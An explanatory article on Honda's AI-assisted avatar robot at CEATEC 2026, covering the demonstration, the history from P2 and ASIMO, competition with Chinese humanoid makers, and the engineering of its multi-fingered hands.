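# Honda's AI-assisted avatar robot at CEATEC 2026

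## What did Honda show at CEATEC 2026?

CEATEC is an annual Japanese technology exhibition. In 2026 it ran from 13 to 16 October at Makuhari Messe, a convention centre in Chiba, east of Tokyo. Honda R&D, the carmaker Honda's research company, gave a live demonstration of its Honda Avatar Robot there. A person controls the robot remotely to handle objects, and Honda is developing AI software to help the robot's hands grasp what that person means to grasp. At CEATEC, a Honda employee controlled it from a small control room on the same stand as the robot.

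CEATEC's full English name is the Combined Exhibition of Advanced Technologies (Global Times, *Combined Exhibition of Advanced Technologies 2026 kicks off in Chiba Prefecture, Japan*, 2026). The exhibitor list that CEATEC (2026) published beforehand had 751 companies on it and ranged from Hitachi and Fujitsu to a seller of ice makers and the Chiba police. On opening day, the news agency EFE reported more than 800 exhibitors in ABC Color's *Robots, IA y Godzilla* (2026) and named AI, robotics and cybersecurity as the themes.

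Robots that learn for themselves got much of the attention. Chiang (2026), in *Japan bets on physical AI as Murata, AWS, Hitachi showcase self-learning robots*, reported advances in autonomous robot learning from large technology companies and research institutes, as part of a Japanese push into "physical AI", the industry's term for AI that controls machines. Honda's exhibit differed somewhat because a person made the decisions. A photograph in Global Times shows another exhibitor controlling a humanoid robot.

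### Operated robots, autonomous robots and the ground between

*Always there for people and to help people*, Honda's introduction to the project, describes an avatar as a representation of the user. The avatar robot acts on the user's behalf in another place. Honda reasons that robots can already carry a camera around a distant site and send back pictures, but people still cannot handle objects there remotely, so the project centres on hands.

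Teleoperation means controlling a robot from a distance, and the person in control is called the operator. In the simplest form, sensors measure the operator's hand movements and the robot's hand repeats them, while cameras send back a view of the result. The operator makes all the judgements, such as what the object is, whether to touch it and where the fingers should go. The robot also copies the operator's mistakes, so if the operator reaches two centimetres short of a screwdriver, the robot does too.

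An autonomous robot works without an operator, using software that selects its movements based on sensor data. Mynavi News' *犬型ロボットが目を合わせて「お手」 電通が研究するロボットの「ファンサ」とは？* (2026) describes one example at CEATEC, a robot dog from Dentsu Lab Tokyo, a creative research group within the advertising company Dentsu. The dog uses image recognition to detect a person nearby and turns its face to meet the person's eyes. When the person holds out a hand, the software locates the palm and gently guides a front paw towards the middle of it, without human control. Dentsu's developers adjusted the program during the show in response to visitors' comments, but the dog is still autonomous because the software selects each movement as the dog acts.

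Shared control is the research term for any scheme in which a person and software jointly determine a robot's movement. One simple way to do it is to average. Let *h* be the hand position that the operator commands and *s* the position that the software computes from its own measurements. The robot's hand then goes to

(1 − *w*)*h* + *ws*,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. With *w* at 0 this is plain teleoperation, and with *w* at 1 the operator has no more say over the position. Take the operator who reaches two centimetres short of the screwdriver. If the software has located the screwdriver correctly and *w* is 0.75, the robot's hand ends up only half a centimetre short. Other schemes divide the job instead of averaging, so that the operator might move the arm while software shapes the fingers.

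Honda calls its version AI-supported remote control. According to Honda, the operator recognises the situation and decides what the robot should do, while the AI estimates the operator's intention and corrects the hand to match. Honda contrasts this with ASIMO, its earlier humanoid robot, which used sensor data about the people around it to select its next action without human intervention. The introduction has no formula for weighting the correction against the operator's own movement.

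When an operator and software share control of a robot's hand, someone watching it close neatly on a bottle cap cannot tell how much of the movement came from the operator's skill and how much from the software.

### What a visitor could see

Most of what is on record about the demonstration comes from Ubergizmo's *Honda Demonstrates Its AI-Assisted Avatar Robot at CEATEC 2026* (2026), published on 14 October after Hubert Nguyen visited the stand and talked to Honda's representatives. CEATEC's exhibitor list places Honda R&D at stand 8H225 in Hall 8, among the general exhibits and with a "student-friendly" tag, but has no description of what the company would show. Many other exhibitors did provide one.

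The robot was a research prototype with no legs, and it could not move around the hall. A Honda staff member operated it live from the control room, a short distance away. Visitors watched but did not use the controls. Nguyen thought this setup focused the presentation on the hands.

Leaving out the legs seems reasonable, since Honda says handling is the missing part of remote work. But it removes a difficulty that a robot would face in two of the settings Honda has in mind, plant rooms and disaster sites, where it has to reach an object and get into a good position before it can grasp anything.

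The short distance is a bigger simplification. Commands and pictures take longer to reach another city than to cross an exhibition stand, and an operator who sees the hand move late will find it harder to steer. Nguyen gives no figure for the delay at the stand, and the set-up could not have tested a long connection. It did partly test whether a person could work the hands without standing beside them.

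Honda kept visitors away from the controls at CEATEC, though it had been more open at Humanoids Summit Tokyo, a robotics event in May 2026. Honda's *HUMANOIDS SUMMIT 2026* (2026), the announcement for its stand there, promised a live demonstration of the avatar robot and invited visitors to try teleoperation. A trial by visitors is more informative than a demonstration by staff, who may have practised the same grasp hundreds of times, because practice can make up for weak assistance. If a stranger manages the grasp at the first attempt, much more of the credit belongs to the software or the design of the hand. Honda may have had an ordinary reason for the restriction at CEATEC, such as queues, but Nguyen does not give one.

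The article also doesn't include any timings or any count of attempts, failures or dropped objects. That is normal for a short trade show report, but it means Nguyen's visit is evidence only that the robot worked under live remote control, not of how well it worked.

### Was the AI assistance running?

Ubergizmo uses the term "AI-Assisted" in its headline and devotes much of the article to the assistance. Software estimates which object the operator intends to grasp, and how, from their eye and hand movements. It uses 3D measurements to correct the hand's position and angle, and readings from cameras and touch sensors to check and adjust the grip. Vibration in the operator's gloves signals contact. Nguyen presents all this as Honda's description of the wider project, and it matches Honda's own introduction step for step. Ubergizmo did not independently verify which of these functions were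 active in the demonstration.

So Nguyen's account fits several different demonstrations. All the functions may have been running, or only some, such as position correction. Or the operator may have been controlling the hands by plain teleoperation, with the AI switched off. The article contains no statement from Honda's representatives about which functions were in use.

The operator's equipment would have been a clue. Honda's software needs sensors in goggles and gloves to track the operator's eye and hand movements. Nguyen does not mention what the operator in the control room was wearing.

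Honda could provide better evidence by having the same operator pick up the same objects with the assistance on and then off, and counting the successes. Or the operator could deliberately aim slightly to one side of an object, in full view of the audience, to show whether the robot's hand still reached the right place. Nguyen reports no such tests.

None of this is a reason to suspect Honda of passing off plain remote control as AI. Honda treats the assistance as essential to making the hand feel natural to operate, so the company had good reason to leave it on in front of an audience. At least some of the software was probably running, but this is an inference from Honda's motives, and nobody has reported seeing it in use.

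### Which tasks, and which hand?

Nguyen does not name any object that the robot handled at CEATEC. He or she mentions picking up a coin, opening a bottle cap and repositioning a screwdriver within the hand, but attributes these examples to Honda's technical documentation rather than to the CEATEC demonstration. All three appear in Honda's introduction to the project.

Neither Nguyen nor the organisers say what the task was in Honda's demonstration, what, if anything, visitors did to disturb it, or what would have counted as failure. ASCII.jp's *配達物を床下に収納する自動お片付けロボがおもしろい* (2026) gives these details for a Keio University demonstration in the Next Generation Park, a different area of the show from the general exhibits where Honda had its stand. Two robots held a sponge between them. Visitors moved one robot about irregularly, and the other followed without dropping or squashing the sponge.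 Keio's Haptics Research Center also showed a remotely operated hand with three movable fingers and a wrist, which lets the operator feel an object's resistance and adjust the force.

The version of the hand is also uncertain, since Honda has publicly described two. Its introduction to the avatar project covers the earlier one. Honda first showed the newer one to the general media at the Tokyo summit in May, according to Response.jp's *ホンダ・ロボティクスプロジェクト初公開！ ヒューマノイド用多肢ハンドのブレイクスルーを実現…Humanoids Summit Tokyo 2026* (2026). Honda's *R&D Monthly Focus* (2026) records live demonstrations of the new hand there, along with a talk by Takahide Yoshiike, who heads Honda's research on frontier robots.

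Honda more likely showed the new hand at CEATEC than the earlier one. It had promised to demonstrate an avatar robot at the event where it launched the new hand, and it would be odd to go back to older hardware five months later. But Nguyen's article does not identify the hand, and its details do not settle the question. The coin, bottle cap and screwdriver come from Honda's account of the earlier hand, while both hands have force sensors in the fingertips and contact sensors elsewhere.

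Webtekno (2026), a Turkish technology site, treats this point as certain, but it should not have. According to its article, the robot at CEATEC has a hand with 16 joints, up to 50 newtons of force at each fingertip (enough to hold up about five kilograms), 288 channels of touch sensing and a record of more than 450,000 endurance cycles. Honda's English description of the new hand includes the 50 newtons and the 288 channels, and Honda's Japanese description includes the endurance cycles. Sixteen is also the number of joints Honda gives for the earlier hand.

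The figures for the new hand therefore come from Honda, but Webtekno cites no source for linking the hand to CEATEC. Nothing in its article suggests a visit to the show, as it doesn't describe a control room, an operator at work or a particular object in the robot's grip. The tasks it lists, including threading a needle, tightening screws and using scissors, are the ones Honda uses to illustrate the new hand. Neither Nguyen's report nor the organisers' list supports the link.

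Webtekno's retelling also changes two details. Honda's Japanese description counts 24,000 lifts of a five-kilogram weight as part of the 450,000 cycles, while Webtekno presents them as additional. Webtekno also says the 288 channels give the operator extensive feedback about the surface and shape of whatever the hand is holding. Honda says the sensors are for precise contact detection and delicate manipulation, which concerns what the robot can measure, not what the operator feels. For the operator, Honda's introduction to the avatar project mentions vibration in the gloves, which is much more limited than feeling an object's shape.

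Webtekno sensibly cautions that success will depend on how the technology performs in changing conditions outside a controlled demonstration. Even if the robot in Chiba had the new hand, the 450,000 cycles Webtekno reports are a result from Honda's endurance testing, not something visitors to the stand could have seen.

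## How did Honda come to build an avatar robot?

Honda worked on walking robots for decades before it made hands the priority. It started robot research in 1986, alongside research on aircraft and automated driving, and wanted a machine that would help people in the places where they live. According to a Honda press kit on its robots (2022), the engineers decided that the machine would have to move around confined indoor spaces and climb stairs, and that two legs would suit it best.

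### P2 and the problem of balance

The first machine, E0, was a pair of legs that took about 15 seconds for each step. It always kept its centre of gravity over the sole of a foot. People instead let their weight move ahead of the supporting foot and catch it with the next step. This is faster and smoother, but a robot that walks this way has to keep correcting its balance.

Honda unveiled P2 in December 1996. The robot carried its batteries and computers on board, so it could walk without a cable. It stood 182 centimetres tall and weighed 210 kilograms, according to Honda's *History of Robotics Development*. It could climb stairs and push a cart.

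According to Honda's technical history of P2, the robot had three ways of staying upright. If it began to tip forward, it pressed its toes down. If it tipped too far for that, it accelerated its upper body forward even harder, which produced a backward push like the one a standing passenger feels when a train pulls away. This left its body ahead of its feet, so it lengthened its next step to catch up. Softer soles let P2 brace itself. Toru Takenaka, who worked on the control system, recalled that the team had first tried to make the feet as rigid as possible, but the robot fell more often.

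An operator could also control P2 remotely by moving a master arm, a device whose movements the robot's arm copied. The operator could tighten bolts this way while feeling the resistance at the robot's hand. Honda therefore had a form of teleoperation 25 years before it announced an avatar robot, though it was only one of P2's several functions.

On 28 April 2026 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body, named P2 an IEEE Milestone, an honour for achievements at least 25 years old. The reasons quoted in Honda's announcement (2026) include P2's part in moving robotics from industrial machines towards mobile ones for social and assistive roles. In IEEE Milestones Wiki's *Milestone-Proposal:Honda's P2, First Bipedal Robot, 1996*, Chiaki Ishikawa and Tadaaki Hasegawa attributed the robot's success more to persistence than to invention. They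 wrote that Honda used ordinary motors and gears and refined them over a long series of prototypes, which it could do because it was a carmaker with a strong prototyping division.

### Why did ASIMO not become a business?

ASIMO followed in 2000. It was smaller than P2 and looked friendlier. Honda tried to earn money from it by renting it out from 2001. Over the next decade, the company added face recognition, running and the ability for several ASIMOs to divide a job. The 2011 model ran at 9 kilometres an hour and could predict where a passer-by was heading to avoid a collision. After a further upgrade in 2013, Honda decided not to pursue faster running or more athletic movement, since neither brought it closer to a robot that was useful in daily life.

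The main obstacle, by Honda's account, was safety. ASIMO could adjust its balance and walk on after a passer-by bumped into it, but it could still fall, and Honda had to consider what would happen if it fell where a child was sitting. Takahide Yoshiike, the head of frontier robotics, who had worked mainly on ASIMO's legs, says in Honda's *P2, the origin of ASIMO, recognized globally as a milestone* (2026) that it was difficult to guarantee complete safety. *Honda revives robotics ambitions after ASIMO*, a Kyodo feature published in Japan Today in summer 2026, describes the risk that a child might suddenly hug the robot and the robot might knock someone over. Honda therefore found it hard to see how the business could grow.

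Honda's *What We Learned From ASIMO* describes two more difficulties. A robot working among people without an operator has to understand a complicated environment and decide what to do, which Honda still found a major challenge after its ASIMOs had walked a combined 7,907 kilometres. The company also thought society would need new laws and some agreement about living with robots before such a machine could be used. Yoshiike estimated that robots moving autonomously among people were another 10 to 20 years away, or longer.

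Honda says less about money. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World* describes Japan's early humanoids as remaining extremely expensive to make, impractical, and useful mostly as publicity for other products. ASIMO fits this description rather well. It rang the opening bell at the New York Stock Exchange in 2002 and conducted an orchestra in the United States in 2008. A safer ASIMO might still have cost too much for anyone to buy as a helper, so safety is probably only part of the explanation.

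The Japan News' *Goodbye Asimo* (2022) reported that Honda had stopped developing ASIMO several years before the robot's retirement in 2022. ASIMO's regular public performances continued until that spring. The last one at Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, was on 31 March, and Miraikan's *About the End of Demonstrations by Humanoid Robot ASIMO* (2022) puts the total there at 15,466 by the end of 2021.

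### Single functions before a whole humanoid

In its March 2022 press kit, Honda said it would now develop various robots, each with a narrower purpose, instead of one humanoid with many abilities, because the narrower robots could reach the public sooner. Honda had already tried other ways for robots to move. One guide robot at Narita airport ran on balls and wheels, and Honda had tested what would happen if it hit a small child.

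Yoshiike says the team chose to work on legs or hands separately, rather than on a complete package, and to offer whatever became useful first, because engineers like to see people use their technology. He does not rule out that Honda will combine the parts into a single humanoid in the distant future.

An avatar robot suits this plan because it avoids the two problems that held ASIMO back. The operator supplies the judgement that ASIMO's software could not, and a robot without legs, like the one at CEATEC, is much less likely to fall on someone. Honda doesn't make this argument explicitly, but it follows from the reasons the company gives for leaving ASIMO behind. However, every robot needs a person at the controls while it works, so it saves the operator a journey but doesn't necessarily reduce the labour needed.

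A good deal of ASIMO survives in the project. According to Yoshiike, engineers who had worked on ASIMO are developing the avatar robot's hand. They brought with them a method of controlling grip that Honda had demonstrated by having ASIMO pour water into a paper cup. The hand that holds the cup must squeeze harder as the cup fills. If two fingertips press on opposite sides of a cup of weight *W*, and the friction coefficient between finger and paper is *μ*, each has to press with a force of at least

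*F* = *W* / (2*μ*).

If the coefficient of friction, *μ*, is 0.5, each finger must press with a force equal to the cup's weight, which is about 0.05 newtons for an empty 5-gram cup. Adding 200 grams of water raises that to about 2 newtons, some forty times as much. A robot that gripped the empty cup that hard might crush it. ASIMO used fingertip sensors to detect the state of what it was holding and adjusted the force as it poured.

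Yoshiike says this technology is now part of the avatar robot's AI support. It is more valuable under remote control, because an operator who cannot feel the cup getting heavier has no good way to know when to tighten the grip. Honda also built the AI support on the software that let ASIMO act without an operator. Yoshiike calls the ability to switch between remote control and AI-supported autonomy the robot's key feature.

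Honda's work on robotic hands goes back to a three-fingered hand from 1997, according to a lecture by Yoshiike that Honda summarises in its report on the IEEE ceremony. The 2011 ASIMO had hands with several fingers. Around 2019, according to Kyodo, robotic fingers became the focus of the research. Honda did most of this work out of public view.

### The fourth dimension

On 30 September 2021, Honda announced three new areas of research: an electric aircraft that takes off vertically, space technology and the avatar robot. Honda (2021) presented them as extensions of its existing mobility business. Cars and motorcycles move in two dimensions and aircraft in three, and Honda assigned the fourth dimension to the robot, which lets its user work in another place without travelling there.

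This works better as a reason for a carmaker to build an avatar robot than as physics, since a distant robot still responds with a delay. Keiji Otsu, who had become president of Honda R&D that April, explained in Honda's *The Challenges of Building the Future* (2022) that the aircraft would shorten travel time and the avatar robot would eliminate it. He also said that Honda R&D had handed the development of mass-production models to its parent company, Honda Motor, which left it free to concentrate on technologies at least ten years ahead.

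The avatar robot Honda announced would stand in for someone who was absent, whereas ASIMO was meant to be a companion in the same room as the people it helped. Honda's examples in the 2022 press kit were an engineer inspecting a product at a distant office, a doctor treating someone who has collapsed in the street, and a worker on Earth doing construction on the Moon. Honda had begun joint research on robots for the Moon with the Japanese space agency JAXA in February 2021. Honda said the robot's hand could already pick up small objects and open a tight jar lid, but the company was still trying to make the hardware smaller. It planned to put the robot to practical use in the 2030s.

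Honda presented the project again at the Japan Mobility Show in 2023. On its page for the exhibit, Honda promoted "virtual travel" and added underwater work to the possible uses. In 2022 Honda had wanted the AI to make up for the operator's poor sense of distance and missing sense of touch. It now wanted the AI to overcome communication delay as well, but didn't explain on the page how it would do so.

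### A new hand in Tokyo

The new hand was first shown publicly at the Humanoids Summit in Tokyo on 28 and 29 May 2026. Honda had described it a month earlier to guests at the P2 ceremony, where Yoshiike said it had finally reached a practical level. The summit audience was more demanding, since many attendees could compare the hand with rival products a few steps away. In humanoid.guide's *Humanoids Summit Tokyo* (2026), Dominik Boemer of FEV Consulting counted about 2,000 participants, more than 35 exhibitors and over 80 journalists.

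Honda demonstrated the hand threading a needle and screwing tiny bolts on and off. Honda had also invited visitors to try the teleoperation, but Boemer does not describe how they did. The Chinese company Unitree also showed remote control, with an operator using a virtual-reality headset and motion trackers to control the whole body of its G1 humanoid.

Response.jp treated the hand as a sign that Honda had never stopped its work on robotics. Yoshiike told the site that the research had continued after the ASIMO project ended and that the team still included people who had worked on it. But people outside the company "kept asking, 'What happened to Honda's robots?'" he told Kyodo.

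### Had China already won?

Yuri Kageyama of the Associated Press thought Chinese companies were clearly the stars of the summit. ABC News' *Humanoids dance and thread needles* (2026) describes newcomers such as Booster Robotics and LimX Dynamics refining technology that Japan and the United States had developed first, often for cheaper mass production. High Torque, another Chinese company, was selling a small dancing robot from $5,500. Even a Japanese project to help with cargo for Japan Airlines used a humanoid with Unitree's machinery inside.

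Tim Hornyak, who wrote a book on Japanese robots, told Kageyama that Japan suffered from "Galapagos syndrome". The phrase refers to Japanese products that develop in isolation, like the animals of the Galapagos Islands, and then don't suit the international market. Hornyak hoped for a Japanese equivalent of the Ford Model T but thought China had "already stolen their lunch".

Chan (2026) writes in *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale* that China's share of production is so large that no Japanese company can hope to compete on volume soon. OODA Loop's *Stuck in the factory*, a brief on Japan's big robot exhibition of December 2025, reports that the country's robots are mostly confined to factories. Four Japanese partners, including the robot maker Tmsuk, said in 2025 that they hoped to catch up with American and Chinese manufacturers and to have a mass-production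 humanoid by March 2029, Science Japan reported.

But Chan also reports that Chinese robot makers have trouble finding buyers, and Kageyama points out that the $5,500 robot cannot wash dishes or help in a car plant. If customers are waiting for robots with useful hands, a company that makes a very good hand could still do well without making the rest of the robot.

Keisuke Tsuta, an assistant chief engineer at Honda, told Kageyama that the hand was stronger and more durable than its rivals, many of which were on display nearby, and that Japanese companies had a record of high-quality mass production. Kageyama's article includes no test results comparing the hands. Yoshiike told Kyodo that the team had wanted to create something original instead of imitating existing technology, even when it did not know how to solve the problems. Honda has applied for a patent on the mechanism that drives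 the fingers.

Originality is a weak reply to Hornyak because products that suffer from Galapagos syndrome are often original and well made, so sales would be a better one. Honda told Kyodo that several businesses had inquired about the hand since May. The company set out forty years ago to build a robot for people's daily lives, but it expects its first customers to be in industry and intends to start with manufacturing, including trials at its own Yorii factory.

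## How does the robotic hand work, and what can it do?

A robotic hand on an assembly line has to turn a screw that weighs less than a gram and then lift a part that weighs several kilograms. People do both with the same fingers, and Honda wants its robotic hands to do the same. The company has explained quite well how its earlier hand works. It has published more impressive figures for the new hand but has said very little about that hand's main mechanism.

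Many factory robots need only a gripper, a simple clamp with two or three jaws. Honda (2022) explained in its press kit that it chose a hand so that people could control the robot intuitively and the robot could use tools made for people.

### Why does strength get in the way of delicacy?

A small electric motor spins fast but has little turning force, or torque, so engineers usually put gears between the motor and the joint. A gear ratio of *N* multiplies the torque by *N* and divides the speed by *N*. Suppose a fingertip 8 centimetres from the knuckle has to press with 50 newtons. The knuckle then needs a torque of 50 × 0.08 = 4 newton metres. If the motor supplies 0.04 newton metres, the gear ratio has to be 100.

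The gears also multiply the motor's friction. If this friction is 1 per cent of the motor's torque, or 0.0004 newton metres, it is a hundred times larger at the knuckle, and an object must push on the fingertip with 0.5 newtons before the motor turns. That is ten times the weight of a 5-gram coin, so software that relied on the motor to detect contact would miss the coin. The motor's inertia, its resistance to changes in speed, grows with the square of the gear ratio. Here it is 10,000 times larger at the joint, which makes the finger hit things harder.

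In *Direct Drive Hands*, Bhatia, Johnson and Mason attribute slow movement and poor force signals to designers' usual preference for clamping force. Their own gripper has no gears or springs, so force and motion pass freely between motor and fingertip. But without gears, the motor in the example above would press with only half a newton.

A robot finger can handle this conflict much as a driver does, by changing gear. *100 [g]-100 [N] Robot Finger with Load-Sensitive Continuously Variable Transmission* (Takaki and Omata, 2006) describes a transmission, made from five links and a coiled spring, that changes its ratio with the load. This lets a finger move quickly until it meets an object and then squeeze hard. The finger joint weighed 99 grams and exerted more than 100 newtons at the fingertip, twice the force Honda gives for its new hand.

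High force in a single finger is therefore not new. Getting that force in every finger of a human-sized hand, while leaving room for sensors and making the hand durable, is harder. *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article in which Alberto Rodriguez, who directs work on robot behaviour at the American company Boston Dynamics, calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off". Rodriguez thinks many current designs sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture. The IEEE Spectrum article is more critical and describes hands that squeeze everything into a human shape as good only for research and demonstrations for now.

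### Counting joints

Makers like to advertise a robotic hand's degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways it can move. A door hinge has one degree of freedom, while the knuckle at the base of a person's index finger has two, because the finger can bend and swing sideways there. The usual count for a whole human hand is 27, according to Nakamura (2026), writing for the Japanese site WirelessWire News.

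An actuated joint is moved by a motor, which can sit inside the joint or pull on it from further away. A passive joint moves only when a spring or an outside object pushes it. A hand can have more actuated joints than degrees of freedom. For example, if one motor always bends two joints together in a fixed proportion, those two joints provide only one degree of freedom.

### How the earlier hand pulls its fingers

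ASIMO had hydraulic hands, with the actuator in its torso. For the avatar robot, Honda put electric motors in the forearm and connected them to the fingers with wires. Because the motors aren't in the fingers, the fingers can be slim and the motors fairly large. Human hands work similarly, with the muscles that do most of the gripping in the forearm.

Honda then built a movable pulley, the device that multiplies force in a construction crane, into each finger. In the simplest case, one end of the wire is fast to the frame, the wire loops round a pulley on the part that has to move, and the motor pulls the other end with a tension *T*. Two strands now pull on the pulley, so the force on it is 2*T*. But when the motor winds in a centimetre of wire, the pulley moves only half a centimetre. With *k* strands, and ignoring friction, the force *F* and the distance *d* are

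*F* = *kT* and *d* = *x*/*k*,

where *x* is the length of wire that the motor winds in. The finger gains force and loses travel in the same proportion, as it would with gears. The advantage of a pulley in the finger is that the multiplication happens at the last step. The wire that runs there from the forearm carries only the lower tension, and friction along the way is lower too.

Honda measured the hand's fingertip force at more than five times ASIMO's. It doesn't give the force in newtons or say how much of the increase comes from the pulleys and how much from the new motors.

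### Stretch and friction

According to Honda's account of the April 2026 lecture, Yoshiike said the wires' stretching and friction had been "major barriers".

The friction comes from bends. If a wire slides round a curved guide through a total angle *φ*, measured in radians, the tension that comes out is

*T*(out) = *T*(in) × *e*^(−*μφ*),

where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. With *μ* at 0.1 and bends that add up to half a turn, a motor that pulls with 100 newtons delivers only about 73 to the finger. Relaxing the grip is worse, because friction now holds the wire the other way. The motor has to reduce its pull to about 53 newtons before the wire at the finger starts to slide back. Until then the motor is turning and the finger isn't moving. Designers can replace the guides with freely turning pulleys, but a hand full of pulleys becomes bulky and complicated.

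Stretch adds to the error. Consider a wire that turns a joint by pulling on a wheel of radius *r*. To bend the joint by an angle *θ*, the motor has to wind in

*x* = *rθ* + *T*/*K*,

where *K* is the stiffness of the wire. The last term is the stretch. If the tension is 100 newtons and the wire needs 250 newtons to stretch by a millimetre, the stretch is 0.4 millimetres. This sounds harmless. But on a wheel with a radius of 8 millimetres it leaves the joint almost 3 degrees short, and a fingertip 8 centimetres away ends up 4 millimetres from where it should be. That is enough to miss a small screw completely.

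Researchers have studied force control in tendon-driven robotic hands for decades. In *Considerations on Force Servo System of Tendon Drive Robotic Hands*, Kaneko, Wada and colleagues (1991) described the behaviour of a tendon in a sheath using two quantities, the tendon's apparent stiffness and the drive's backlash, or lost movement. They then examined how both affect a robot finger's force control.

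Honda's remedy is to measure the tension. Software can then calculate the stretch from *T* and *K* and make the motor wind in that much more wire. Friction is harder to correct for because the angle *φ* changes as the finger curls. This is presumably why Honda combines its tension sensor readings with the bending angles of the fingers. Honda says the combination gives accurate control, but hasn't published the size of the remaining error.

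### Eleven motors for sixteen joints

The earlier hand has four fingers, including the thumb, with 16 joints driven by 11 motors. Software can control at most one movement per motor independently, or 11 in total, so something else has to determine the other five.

One way to do this is to link two joints so that they always bend in the same proportion. Human fingers have something like it, since most people cannot bend the last joint of a finger without bending the middle one as well. Another way is to run a single wire past two joints and let the object decide. If the wheels at the joints have radii *r*₁ and *r*₂, the motor controls only the sum

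*x* = *r*₁*θ*₁ + *r*₂*θ*₂.

If a bottle stops the finger's first joint, the motor keeps pulling and the second joint keeps bending, so the finger wraps around the bottle. This works without data on the bottle's exact shape, but the software cannot set the joint angles *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ separately, which matters for a careful fingertip pinch. Honda has not explained which joints share a motor or how they share it.

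Using fewer motors makes the forearm smaller and lighter, and Honda says 11 motors are enough for most of the hand shapes people use in daily life. This is plausible because people rarely move every joint of the hand independently. The claim is probably least true for tool use, where one finger often has to hold still while the one next to it pushes.

Honda also had to design a motor for long, hard grips. When a hand holds the lid of a glass jar, its motors barely turn, but they draw current constantly and heat up. Torque rises with the current, but heat rises with the square of the current, so gripping twice as hard produces four times the heat. For the avatar robot, Honda used what it had learned from ASIMO about getting high power from light motors. The finished hand could pick up coins, open bottles and pull the tab on a drinks can.

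### What is the Willow Drive?

Honda calls the new hand's finger mechanism the Willow Drive. Honda's web page *Multi-Fingered Hand* says the drive is precise enough to thread a needle and strong enough to press with 50 newtons, but does not describe any of its parts. The fullest description seems to come from Yoshiike, who said in the Kyodo feature in Japan Today that the mechanism "bends like a willow, while still delivering force efficiently".

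Honda has not said whether the hand still uses wires. Kyodo's reporter, Kie Koshika, introduces the drive right after explaining that conventional robotic fingers use motors and wires, which makes them less durable. This context and Yoshiike's complaint about stretch and friction suggest that Honda has dropped the wires, or at least relies on them less. But Yoshiike's comparison to a willow branch implies only that the drive uses something flexible, which could be a bendable rod, a belt or a better kind of cable.

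Honda's patent application should eventually settle this. Patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after the first filing, so if Honda filed shortly before it unveiled the hand, the details could remain secret until late 2027. The five research papers listed on Honda's Japanese page for the hand are less helpful, because their titles suggest that they deal with control and machine learning, not the drive.

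The number of motors is unclear too. Honda lists the new hand as having 16 degrees of freedom and 16 actuated joints. Taken strictly, this means that every joint moves independently, which would normally require at least 16 motors, five more than before. Such independent movement would make the hand better at working with tools. But companies often use "degrees of freedom" loosely to mean joints, and the earlier hand also had 16 joints.

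The willow comparison may also refer to how the hand responds to collisions. Honda says that if the fingers hit an obstacle at 1.23 metres per second, the system detects the collision and switches to a control mode that absorbs the force. The joints turn at up to 180 degrees per second, so the tip of a straight 8-centimetre finger swinging from the knuckle would reach only about 0.25 metres per second. The test therefore seems to represent an arm swinging the hand into something. Software provides at least part of the softness, since the control mode changes, and the drive itself may provide the rest.

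### How strong is 50 newtons?

According to Honda, each fingertip can exert up to 50 newtons continuously, and can sustain that maximum for up to 150 seconds. Kyodo reports that the hand lifts objects of up to 5 kilograms with its fingertips. The two figures are consistent, but only just. For a pinch between two opposed contacts, the formula for ASIMO's paper cup applies again:

*F* = *W* / (2*μ*) = (5 × 9.81) / (2 × 0.5) ≈ 49 newtons.

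With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each contact needs 49 of the 50 newtons available. Accelerating the object upward at 1 metre per second squared would take 54 newtons per contact. If a film of oil cut the coefficient to 0.4, each contact would need 61 newtons just to hold the object still.

Extra fingers wouldn't help much when the hand pinches an object between its fingers and thumb, because the thumb has to match the fingers' total force and Honda gives the same limit for every fingertip. To carry 5 kilograms comfortably, the hand needs a rubbery surface with more friction, or it has to hook its fingers under the load so that the weight rests on them. Honda does not describe the grip used in its lifting test.

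Reports in April 2026 gave a figure of 12 kilograms-force, or about 118 newtons, more than double Honda's 50 newtons. Honda's account of Yoshiike's April lecture gives only the 50 newtons. The discrepancy remains unexplained, but the higher figure could be a brief maximum, since Honda calls its 50 newtons a continuous force, or the total for several fingers.

Response.jp describes the new hand as about twice as strong as a person's, but the comparison means little without the kind of strength and the time involved. People can pinch much harder for a second than for two and a half minutes, so the hand probably does best against people on endurance. In a factory, its 150-second limit is long enough for tightening a lid or fitting a part, but too short for holding a heavy component in place while someone else fastens it. Honda doesn't say what stops the hand after 150 seconds. If ordinary electric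 motors supply the force, the most likely reason is overheating, in which case the hand could hold a lighter load for much longer.

### How long does it last?

Honda reports more than 450,000 test cycles under various loads at the fingertips. If a robot in a factory grasps something every ten seconds, it makes 360 grasps an hour and 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. The test then corresponds to

450,000 / 2,880 ≈ 156 shifts,

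or about seven months of weekday work. A factory that ran the robot round the clock would get there in 52 days.

This is respectable for such a complicated device. It is also a minimum, because Honda says that the hand completed the cycles, not that it broke afterwards. But only 24,000 of the cycles were 5-kilogram lifts, which is a little more than eight shifts at the same pace. The total offers some reassurance to a buyer who wants the hand for small parts, but one who wants it to lift heavy castings all day has evidence for less than two weeks of work. Both would also need to know how many hands Honda tested and whether it replaced any parts during the test.

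### What can the hand feel?

Each fingertip contains a six-axis force sensor, which measures force in three directions and twisting about three axes. This tells software much more than whether the finger is touching something. Let *F*(n) be the force pressing straight into an object and *F*(t) the force dragging sideways along its surface. The object starts to slip when

*F*(t) > *μF*(n),

so a controller that sees the sideways force approaching this limit can tighten the grip before anything falls. The twisting measurements help to locate the contact. If a force of 2 newtons produces a torque of 0.01 newton metres about the sensor's centre, its line of action passes 5 millimetres from that centre.

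These sensors cover only the fingertips. Honda has also spread tactile sensors with a total of 288 channels, or streams of measurements, over the four fingers and palm, but it hasn't published their layout. The hand needs this wider coverage when it wraps around a tool, because most of the contact is then away from the fingertips and a camera can't see the surfaces that are touching. Kyodo reports that the sensors detect an object's shape and that the fingers use this to turn a component the right way round before assembly.

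Honda doesn't give a channel count for the earlier hand, so there is no way to tell how much finer the new hand's sense of touch is.

### Needles, screws and scissors

Honda shows the new hand threading a needle, tightening a small screw with its fingertips, turning a bolt and cutting with scissors. Kyodo adds that the hand can hold a screw 1.6 millimetres in diameter between thumb and index finger, rotate it and insert it into a hole.

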